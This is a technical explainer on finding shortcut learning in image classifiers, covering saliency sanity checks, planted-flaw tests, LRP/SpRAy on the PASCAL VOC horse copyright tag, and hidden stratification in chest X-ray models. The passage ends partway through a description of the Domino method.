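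*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses counterfactual images, because a photograph has no words to strike out. A person sees a photograph next to an altered version and either accepts the altered version for correcting the classifier or discards it. For comparison, a "random teacher" decides by coin flip, to separate the effect of the person's judgement from that of having more images.

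### How often the snow matters, and where it came from

LIME's explanation of the husky on snow applies only to that photograph and to altered copies close to it. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that snow decided the label in general because they had run the classifier on 60 other photographs and looked at which ones it labeled wolves. The husky's explanation doesn't show how often snow decides the label, and it would look much the same if snow did so in only one photograph out of fifty.

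Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining the whole classifier by picking a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most often. This works for text because the same word appears in many documents. But a segment of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in the next, so someone has to decide, for example, that white patches in two photographs are both snow. They left the problem for images to future work.

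The explained photograph also cannot show how the classifier came to depend on snow. In the newsgroup example, LIME highlighted the word "Posting", but to find the reason Ribeiro and colleagues had to go back to the training data, where the word occurs in 22% of the posts and 99% of those are in the "Atheism" class. They knew the reason for the wolves because they had chosen the photographs themselves. Someone who had only the husky photograph and its highlighted snow could guess the reason, as many of the students presumably did, but could not check it. That person also could not tell whether one wolf on grass among the twenty photographs would have prevented the mistake, as the one landbird on water eventually did for the birds. Finding out would require adding such a photograph and training the classifier again.

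## Networks with planted flaws: testing single-input explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues planted a flaw in their wolf classifier to see whether people would notice it. Researchers have since used planted flaws to test the explanation methods themselves. These methods are hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. If a heatmap highlights a wolf's head, the network may rely on the head, or the method may highlight anything with a sharp outline, regardless of what the network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that people may also call a correct heatmap bad because it highlights a shortcut that the network really uses.

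The solution is to train a network to rely on a known feature. Researchers add a mark to the training images of one class and train the network. To confirm that it relies on the mark, they add the mark to new images and count how many the network then classifies differently. Then they compute heatmaps and check whether they highlight the mark. They also need a network that doesn't use the mark, for comparison. If a method highlights the mark for both networks, it is responding to the picture rather than the network.

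### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier test that needs no planted flaw. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, destroying what the network had learned, and checks whether its heatmaps change. A heatmap that looks the same afterward contains no information about the weights.

Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They replaced Inception's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, one block at a time from the output layer down, until no learned weights were left. In a variant, they randomized a single layer and left the others intact.

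The comparison covered seven methods. Five were the plain gradient, its smoothed version SmoothGrad, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The sixth, guided backpropagation, computes a gradient layer by layer from the output back to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at each activation function, which gives crisp pictures. The seventh, guided Grad-CAM, multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

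The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was scrambled. Those from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods passed. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. On structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two images look, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

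Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, because pixels that match the baseline get zero whatever the weights are. Randomization did change the signs, which a map of absolute values doesn't show. The rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

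In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its strokes were evidence for the answer. Some of the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

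Later critics agree that a heatmap should depend on the network, but doubt that the test can rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and for the trained network this is correct. They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation's heatmaps depend on the weights in at least one task.

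Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test favors noisy heatmaps. A method that outputs random dots gets an excellent score because two unrelated patterns of random dots barely resemble each other. They also explained why a good heatmap should stay partly the same after the upper layers are scrambled. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the weights above them can't use it, and the lake should be dark in the heatmaps from both before and after scrambling. When they blurred the regions that each method rated highest and measured how far the class probability fell, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

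Researchers still run the test but rely on it less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and reports structural similarities of about 0.45 to 0.56 between heatmaps from before and after scrambling the last three layers of VGG16, an older image network. Identical heatmaps would score 1. Binder and colleagues argue that the ideal score is above zero, but nobody knows how far above, so it is unclear whether 0.5 is good.

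### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Scrambling can show that a method ignores the network, but not that its heatmaps are right. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps on networks with planted shortcuts. They trained small six-layer networks and ResNet-50s on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart.

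Each flawed network had one of three shortcuts, attached to a single class:

- a hospital tag with the letters "MGH"
- a distinctive pattern of vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which is hard to notice

For the hand X-rays, the marked class was pre-puberty. To measure how much a network relied on a mark, the researchers added the mark to images that the network had placed in other classes and recorded how many moved to the marked class. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85% moved, and as healthy if fewer than 10% moved for each mark.

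They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the mark. On their scale, a structural similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. The images in every row below contain the mark.

| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed, hand X-rays with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
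| Healthy, hand X-rays with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed, dogs with tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Healthy, dogs with tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Flawed, hand X-rays with blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first row looks encouraging, and guided backpropagation, which failed in 2018, scores best. The problem is in the second and fourth rows. The healthy networks ignored the tag, but their heatmaps also highlighted it, and for the dogs the scores were nearly the same as for the flawed networks. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the four methods revealed the blur.

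All this assumes that somebody looks at tagged images. An engineer who suspects the tag will, but one who has never thought of it may look only at untagged X-rays, where no heatmap can highlight it. For untagged hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of flawed and healthy networks and found similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By their own scale, the lower figures mean that the heatmaps differed. But an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison, and nothing in its heatmap would lead her to a tag that isn't in the picture.

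The study also tested two other kinds of explanation, which had the same limitation. TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied the flaws as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal any flaw. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on one prediction. When the network was flawed, more of the top-ranked images contained the mark, but only if the user had picked a marked image to explain.

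In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who saw only the flawed network's answers gave it a median rating of 4. Without a warning about shortcuts, each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, making people more cautious but not leading them to reject the network. With a warning, the median was 2 among people who saw TCAV scores and still 3 among those who saw heatmaps or influential training images.

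*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply, proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all.

### An impossibility theorem

Better heatmap methods may not solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved a limit on a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem concerns questions about how the score behaves when a feature changes by up to $\delta$ from its present value. For example, a user might ask whether the score responds to the brightness of a watermark, or whether it rises or falls as the watermark gets brighter.

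The theorem has three conditions.

- The method is complete (its attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline) and linear, which here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the same attribution as it would from its own function alone.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image usually does.
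- The network belongs to a class of models rich enough to behave in either of the ways the user is considering near the image and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks with the common ReLU activation function meet this condition if they are reasonably large.

Now take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. Call the rule's worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour its specificity, and of recognising the second its sensitivity. Then

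$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such rule has a guarantee better than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. A watermark's brightness can range from 0 to 1. It is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and the user wants to know how the score changes between 0.7 and 0.9. The table lists scores for five networks, and each network's score is linear between the listed values.

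| Network | Score at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | +1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Networks A, B and C all get 0.5, although near the image A's score does not change with the watermark, B's rises and C's falls. A rule that outputs "the network responds to the watermark" with probability 90% when the attribution is 0.5 is right about B 90% of the time but right about A only 10% of the time. Network E gets zero, although near the image it responds exactly as B does. The general proof likewise keeps the behaviour near the image fixed and changes the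 score further away to give the attribution any desired value. Linearity allows other features to be included without changing the result.

The plain gradient distinguishes A, B and C. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives correct answers to questions about sufficiently small changes, though it too can fail for larger ones.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients is misleading on any particular trained network. Real networks may be less awkward than C or E, and the theorem doesn't apply to linear models such as the bird classifier. It also doesn't affect what these methods do by definition, which is divide the difference between the score and the baseline score.

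To see whether the methods do better in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the network's score, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods performed close to chance. I would not read too much into the image result, because each feature was a single pixel, changed by at most a tenth of its range, while a hospital tag covers many pixels.

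 The theorem itself does extend to groups of features.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then putting it to the network. To learn whether the score responds to a watermark, change the watermark and run the network again. They also calculate how many trials this takes. Suppose the score can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of width $\delta$. Then $n$ randomly chosen trial values detect the response with probability

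$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and a score that doesn't respond never causes a false alarm. With $L=1$, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five trials give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 trials for a little over 90%. For a large network $L$ is usually unknown, so the formula is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee.

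It is much easier to answer the narrower question of whether a particular feature changes a network's answer. In the 2022 study of planted shortcuts, researchers established which networks were flawed by pasting in the tag and counting the changed answers, without using heatmaps. Another such test is to replace the land behind a bird with water. But someone has to think of the tag or the background first. Heatmaps can still help by suggesting candidates, provided that someone tests these directly before anyone believes them.

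### Recent tests with known answers

Newer benchmarks try to calculate the correct attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose formulas are known and derives the correct attributions relative to a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's true importance by intervention, an approach similar to the direct query.

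Attributions do well when the model is simple. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with an ideal model whose score is the share of an object's pixels that are visible, so the correct attribution gives equal credit to every pixel of the object and none to the rest. Across 574 photographs, Shapley methods that divided each picture along its own contours came closer to this answer than those that used fixed rectangles, given the same computing budget. Because the model only adds pixels together, the test shows how well a method traces an object, but not how well it works on a real network.

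Tests on trained networks are less favourable. *Feature salience* (2026) applies five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to pictures with and without watermarks, alongside two baselines that use no network. It concludes that a feature's salience drives explanations more than its usefulness for the task does. That would explain the healthy dog networks whose heatmaps highlighted the tag.

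*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the flaw by training classifiers with a planted shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rises, a classifier can rely less on the real content of the images, so attributions to real concepts should shrink along with its accuracy on clean images. A working method would therefore show a strong positive correlation between the two. One established method, which fits a simpler model based on concepts to the classifier, had a correlation of −0.84 on photographs of celebrities, because its attributions rose sharply at the 100% rate, where accuracy collapsed. On a collection of everyday scenes, the correlation was −0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero.

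### When methods disagree

Two heatmaps that disagree may both be correct. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations of the same general type to how they fill in missing features and how they treat features that act together. The bird classifier has no features that act together, but different ways of filling in missing features are enough to produce two different answers for the waterbird on land.

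Here the four shape cues count as one feature. The earlier SHAP calculation for this bird filled in missing features with averages over all ten training images. The conditional version uses only the training images that match the feature already known. All five training waterbirds are on water, so learning first that the bird has a waterbird's shape raises the expected logit from 0.18 to 1.4. All four training images with a land background show landbirds, so learning first that the background is land lowers it to −1.4. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders, shape first and background first, gives the second row.

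| Missing features filled in from | Shape | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all training images | +0.50 | −1.08 |
| matching training images | +1.11 | −1.69 |

Both rows have the same sum. The first describes what the classifier does with each cue, while the second describes how much each cue changes what an observer should expect, including what the shape suggests about the background. The choice matters to anyone looking for shortcuts, because the conditional version would still give the background −0.25 if the background weight were zero and the classifier ignored it.

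Related features also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly related features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulation with two correlated features of equal effect, their order flipped about half the time under each of two versions of SHAP. Neither order is a mistake in this case, since a ranking has to put one feature first. When the effects differed by 0.10, the order still flipped 48% of the time under one version and 34% under the other.

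Settings within a single method can have a similar effect. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines networks that detect floods in radar images, describes how attributions change with the way a method covers up parts of the image. It treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks, but warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. This happened with the healthy dog networks, where all four methods agreed on the tag although the networks were not using it.

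## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag: grouping thousands of heatmaps

Researchers added the tags and stripes in these experiments deliberately, but PASCAL VOC 2007 contained an accidental shortcut. Many research groups used this collection of 9,963 photographs to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photographs had a horse-picture website's copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, and the tag went unnoticed for most of a decade.

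In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) computed heatmaps for two systems that recognised the collection's 20 kinds of object, and noticed that one relied on the copyright tag to recognise horses. That system was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. The neural network they trained for the same task relied on the horse and its rider.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

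A Fisher-vector classifier describes the pattern of edges in small patches across a picture. It compares the patches with 256 typical patterns, fitted to the training photographs, and records how the patches differ from them on average. It does this for the whole picture and again for seven parts (three strips and four quarters). A linear rule then turns these numbers into a score for each class. Because each part has its own numbers, the rule can give weight to a pattern in one corner and ignore it elsewhere.

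The network had already been trained on ImageNet, and Bach and colleagues trained it further on PASCAL VOC 2012. They tested both systems on the 2007 test photographs and measured average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks the photographs containing an object above the others.

| Class | Fisher vector | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
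| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The Fisher-vector classifier and the network are about one percentage point apart on horses. Erasing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher-vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output.

Much the same team also ran the test in reverse in a later study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The study also compared all the tagged and untagged horses in the test set. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of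 the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network found about the same share of both.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset with separate classes for zebras and sorrel horses. However, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a neural network did use the watermark in one of the horse photographs, and the rider in another.

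### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2015. LRP divides the score among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the pixels. A neuron's share is its relevance. If neuron $i$ has the value $x_i$ and feeds neuron $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$. The basic rule splits the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

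$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Suppose a picture has just two features, a horse and a tag, each with the value 1. Two neurons, A and B, each output the weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if that sum is negative.

- A = 3 × horse + 1 × tag = 4
- B = −1 × horse + 2 × tag = 1
- Score = 1 × A + 2 × B = 6

A contributed 4 to the score and B contributed 2, so these are their relevances. The horse contributed 3 to A and the tag contributed 1. These add up to A's relevance of 4, so the horse gets 3 and the tag gets 1. The horse contributed −1 to B and the tag contributed 2. These add up to 1, but B's relevance is 2, so each is doubled, and the horse gets −2 and the tag gets 4. In total, the horse has 3 − 2 = 1 and the tag has 1 + 4 = 5, which add up to the score of 6.

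The rule produces enormous shares when a neuron's inputs almost cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. One variant therefore adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator. Bach and colleagues used $\epsilon=100$ for the Fisher-vector classifier because it gave the best heatmaps in their tests, even though the shares then no longer add up exactly to the score. Another variant counts only positive contributions. In the example, all of B's relevance then goes to the tag, and the horse and the tag end up with 3 each. So LRP's results, like LIME's, can change with its settings.

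Removing the tag lowers the score by only 3, although the tag's relevance is 5. Without the tag, A is 3 and B is 0, so the score falls from 6 to 3. The researchers also used different variants for their two classifiers, which makes the heatmaps harder to compare. The effect of erasing the tag is better evidence of how the classifiers differ than the look of their heatmaps.

### Sorting the heatmaps into groups

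Bach and colleagues found the tag by looking at heatmaps, which takes too long when there are thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. SpRAy handles one class at a time and uses only the heatmaps, whereas other methods group images by their content or by the training images that influenced them.

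1. LRP produces a heatmap for every photograph of the class, in this case the test photographs of horses.
2. SpRAy shrinks each heatmap to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance within each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. It builds a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most like it. For $n$ heatmaps, they set $k=\log n$.
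4. It writes the links as a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and computes the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$. The matrix $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. In practice they used a rescaled version of $L$, so that they could compare classes of different sizes.
5. It lists the eigenvalues of $L$, which are numbers that summarise how the graph hangs together, from smallest to largest. A sudden jump between neighbours is an eigengap, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of groups.
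6. A standard clustering method uses the matching eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group. A person then looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

The fifth step works because $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for every group with no links to the rest. In an example with four heatmaps, one link joins 1 and 2, and another joins 3 and 4. The table shows the effect of adding a third link, between 2 and 3.

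| Strength of the link between 2 and 3 | Eigenvalues |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 |
| 1 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 |

The first two rows have a clear jump after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. In the last row, the four heatmaps form a chain, and no single jump stands out.

For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, there were jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues described four strategies:

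- a horse and its rider
- the tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other things found at riding events
- the tag in wide pictures

They ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's heatmaps. In both cases the largest jump between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single group. So the groups reflect how the Fisher-vector classifier used the pictures, and sorting the pictures by appearance would not have produced them.

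The tag is probably split between two groups because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the picture. SpRAy compares where the relevance is and has no information about what is there, so a tag that appeared in random places would be harder to find this way.

### A shortcut nobody had noticed

The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was a check on SpRAy rather than a discovery. The aeroplane results are better evidence that the method is useful. The eigenvalues of the network's aeroplane heatmaps had unusually large gaps between them, and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture.

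The cause was the padding the researchers had added to oblong photographs. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels along the border. When the photograph showed an aeroplane in a clear sky, this created smooth blue bands above and below it, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

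They tested the finding by making the pictures square in other ways, such as cropping them, mirroring the edges or filling the bands with random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs, and noise lowered it most. In photographs without an aeroplane, adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

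The network depends more on the plane than on these bands to recognise aeroplanes, its second-best class. Most of the relevance in its aeroplane heatmaps is on the plane, which may be why nobody had noticed the bands.

### Why the test errors gave no hint

The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that relied on it got those test photographs right. A search of the test results for groups with unusually many errors would have missed the tagged horses, because the Fisher-vector classifier did especially well on them.

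The bird classifier's test set included birds on mismatched backgrounds, which exposed its reliance on the background early in training. In PASCAL VOC, no photograph of a car or cow had a horse website's tag on it, so the tag caused no false alarms. Testing on horse photographs from another source would probably have revealed a drop in accuracy, as testing on web pages did for the newsgroup classifier, but not the reason for it.

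Comparing the two classifiers' scores class by class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would not have helped either. Birds, dogs and sheep stood out because the network was much better at them. Horses, boats and aeroplanes, the three classes where SpRAy had pointed to a problem, did not stand out. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them and treated parts of the boats themselves as evidence against the class.

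Comparing accuracy across groups can mislead even when someone knows which feature to check. Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead. These photographs usually show the horse from the front, in mid-jump, so its pose could explain why the network did better on them.

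### What the groups can miss

Grouping heatmaps does not correct misleading ones. SpRAy could have grouped the misleading heatmaps of the healthy dog networks and led researchers to suspect a shortcut that the networks did not use. Someone still has to test the suspected feature directly, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the blue bands.

SpRAy also works best when a classifier treats some pictures of a class differently from others. The Fisher-vector classifier relied on water in almost all boat photographs, and the analysis found only one or two weakly separated groups besides the main one. If a classifier used the same shortcut in the same place in every picture, all the heatmaps would be alike and there might be no gap.

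Someone then has to recognise what a group has in common. This is easy for a copyright tag, but a mark on a medical scan may mean nothing to an engineer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tries SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. It also states that the method's usefulness depends on knowledge of the subject, and that the 2019 study gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other ways of forming groups. One possible reason is that spectral clustering can find groups with irregular shapes.

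Clustering also does not test whether a pattern across a whole dataset is stronger than chance would produce. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes such a test. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to a network, and compares the rankings of different networks. SpRAy's main attraction is that it needs only one network, and this test loses that advantage.

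### Networks trained without labels

Developers now often build classifiers on top of a network that someone else trained without class labels, so a shortcut in that network can affect many classifiers at once. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) examined several such networks. Its main analysis extends LRP to explain why a network treats two pictures as similar, rather than clustering heatmaps.

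These networks turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$. To measure how similar two pictures are, Kauffmann and colleagues multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. Their method, BiLRP, divides this sum among pairs of patches, one from each picture:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes\mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')) .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying the relevance of every patch in $x$ by that of every patch in $x'$. A large product for two patches means that together they make the pictures similar.

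PubMedCLIP, a network for medical images, represented two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had writing on them. A classifier built on this network reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. All the COVID-19 cases came from one collection, and on that collection's images accuracy was 75.2%, with 40% of the negative X-rays labelled positive. The test set had only 25 negatives from this collection, so that is about 10 images. Unlike in the horse example, the errors were in the test set, but finding them required sorting the X-rays by source, whereas BiLRP highlighted the writing without that information.

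General-purpose networks had shortcuts too. Kauffmann and colleagues built classifiers for types of truck and species of fish, then tested them on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped. They pasted a logo on every truck picture, and for fish they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
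| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match differently cropped versions of one picture, and a person in the middle may be enough for that. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training methods from that of the data.

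They found a less visible shortcut in a system that spots faulty products by comparing photographs with pictures of flawless ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported shortcuts in every detector it studied. In the newer case, heatmaps that separated coarse from fine detail showed that the detector relied partly on pixel-level noise. When the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures first made the detector much less sensitive to this change. With the better method, its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, was 0.93 with the blur and 0.80 without it.

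## Chest X-ray classifiers: finding the groups of images on which a network fails

Sorting the X-rays by collection revealed the COVID-19 classifier's errors. This was possible because each X-ray's source was on record, but often nobody has recorded the property that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the medically important failures of imaging systems don't always correspond to the information developers have, such as a patient's age or sex.

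The best-known example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020). The team studied a network trained on part of a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air outside the lung presses it inwards. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and measured the network's performance on each group separately.

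| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. The network gives each X-ray a score, and its users pick a threshold above which an X-ray counts as positive. The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of collapsed lungs the network detects against the share of other X-rays it flags by mistake. The AUC is the probability that a random X-ray with a collapsed lung scores higher than a random X-ray without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

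In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The network did worst on the patients without one, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated collapse can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. This weakness is hard to see in the overall performance figure, which mostly reflects the treated patients.

The three figures are slightly inconsistent. If both groups had been compared with the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues probably used different negatives for the two groups, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But a second measure is also higher for the group with drains, where 90% of the network's positive predictions were correct, compared with 60% in the group without.

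They called the problem hidden stratification and tested whether a computer could have found the group without the radiologist. They used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, to cluster the X-rays of collapsed lungs by their values in the network's last layer. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The procedure failed on X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands, where the two clusters hardly differed in the properties of interest.

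### What counts as an error slice

An error slice is a set of inputs $S$ that share a describable property and on which the network errs much more often than elsewhere:

$$P(\text{error}\mid x\in S)\;>\;P(\text{error}\mid x\notin S)+\varepsilon .$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ depends on the application. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used ten percentage points in their experiments.

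A useful group of images must share a property as well as have a high error rate. Any 50 misclassified X-rays have an error rate of 100%, but unless they have something in common, nobody can tell which future patients are at risk. The group must also include the images with that property that the network classifies correctly, so the error rate for "collapsed lungs without a drain" is calculated over all such X-rays. Slice discovery has to find these groups, whereas measuring worst-group accuracy requires a list of them in advance.

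### Domino, step by step

Domino, the method Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, needs labelled images and the network's predictions for them, but not the network's weights.

1. A separate network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino uses networks trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP for photographs. For X-rays, the researchers trained one on images and radiologists' reports.
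2. If the embeddings are long, Domino compresses them to 128 numbers.
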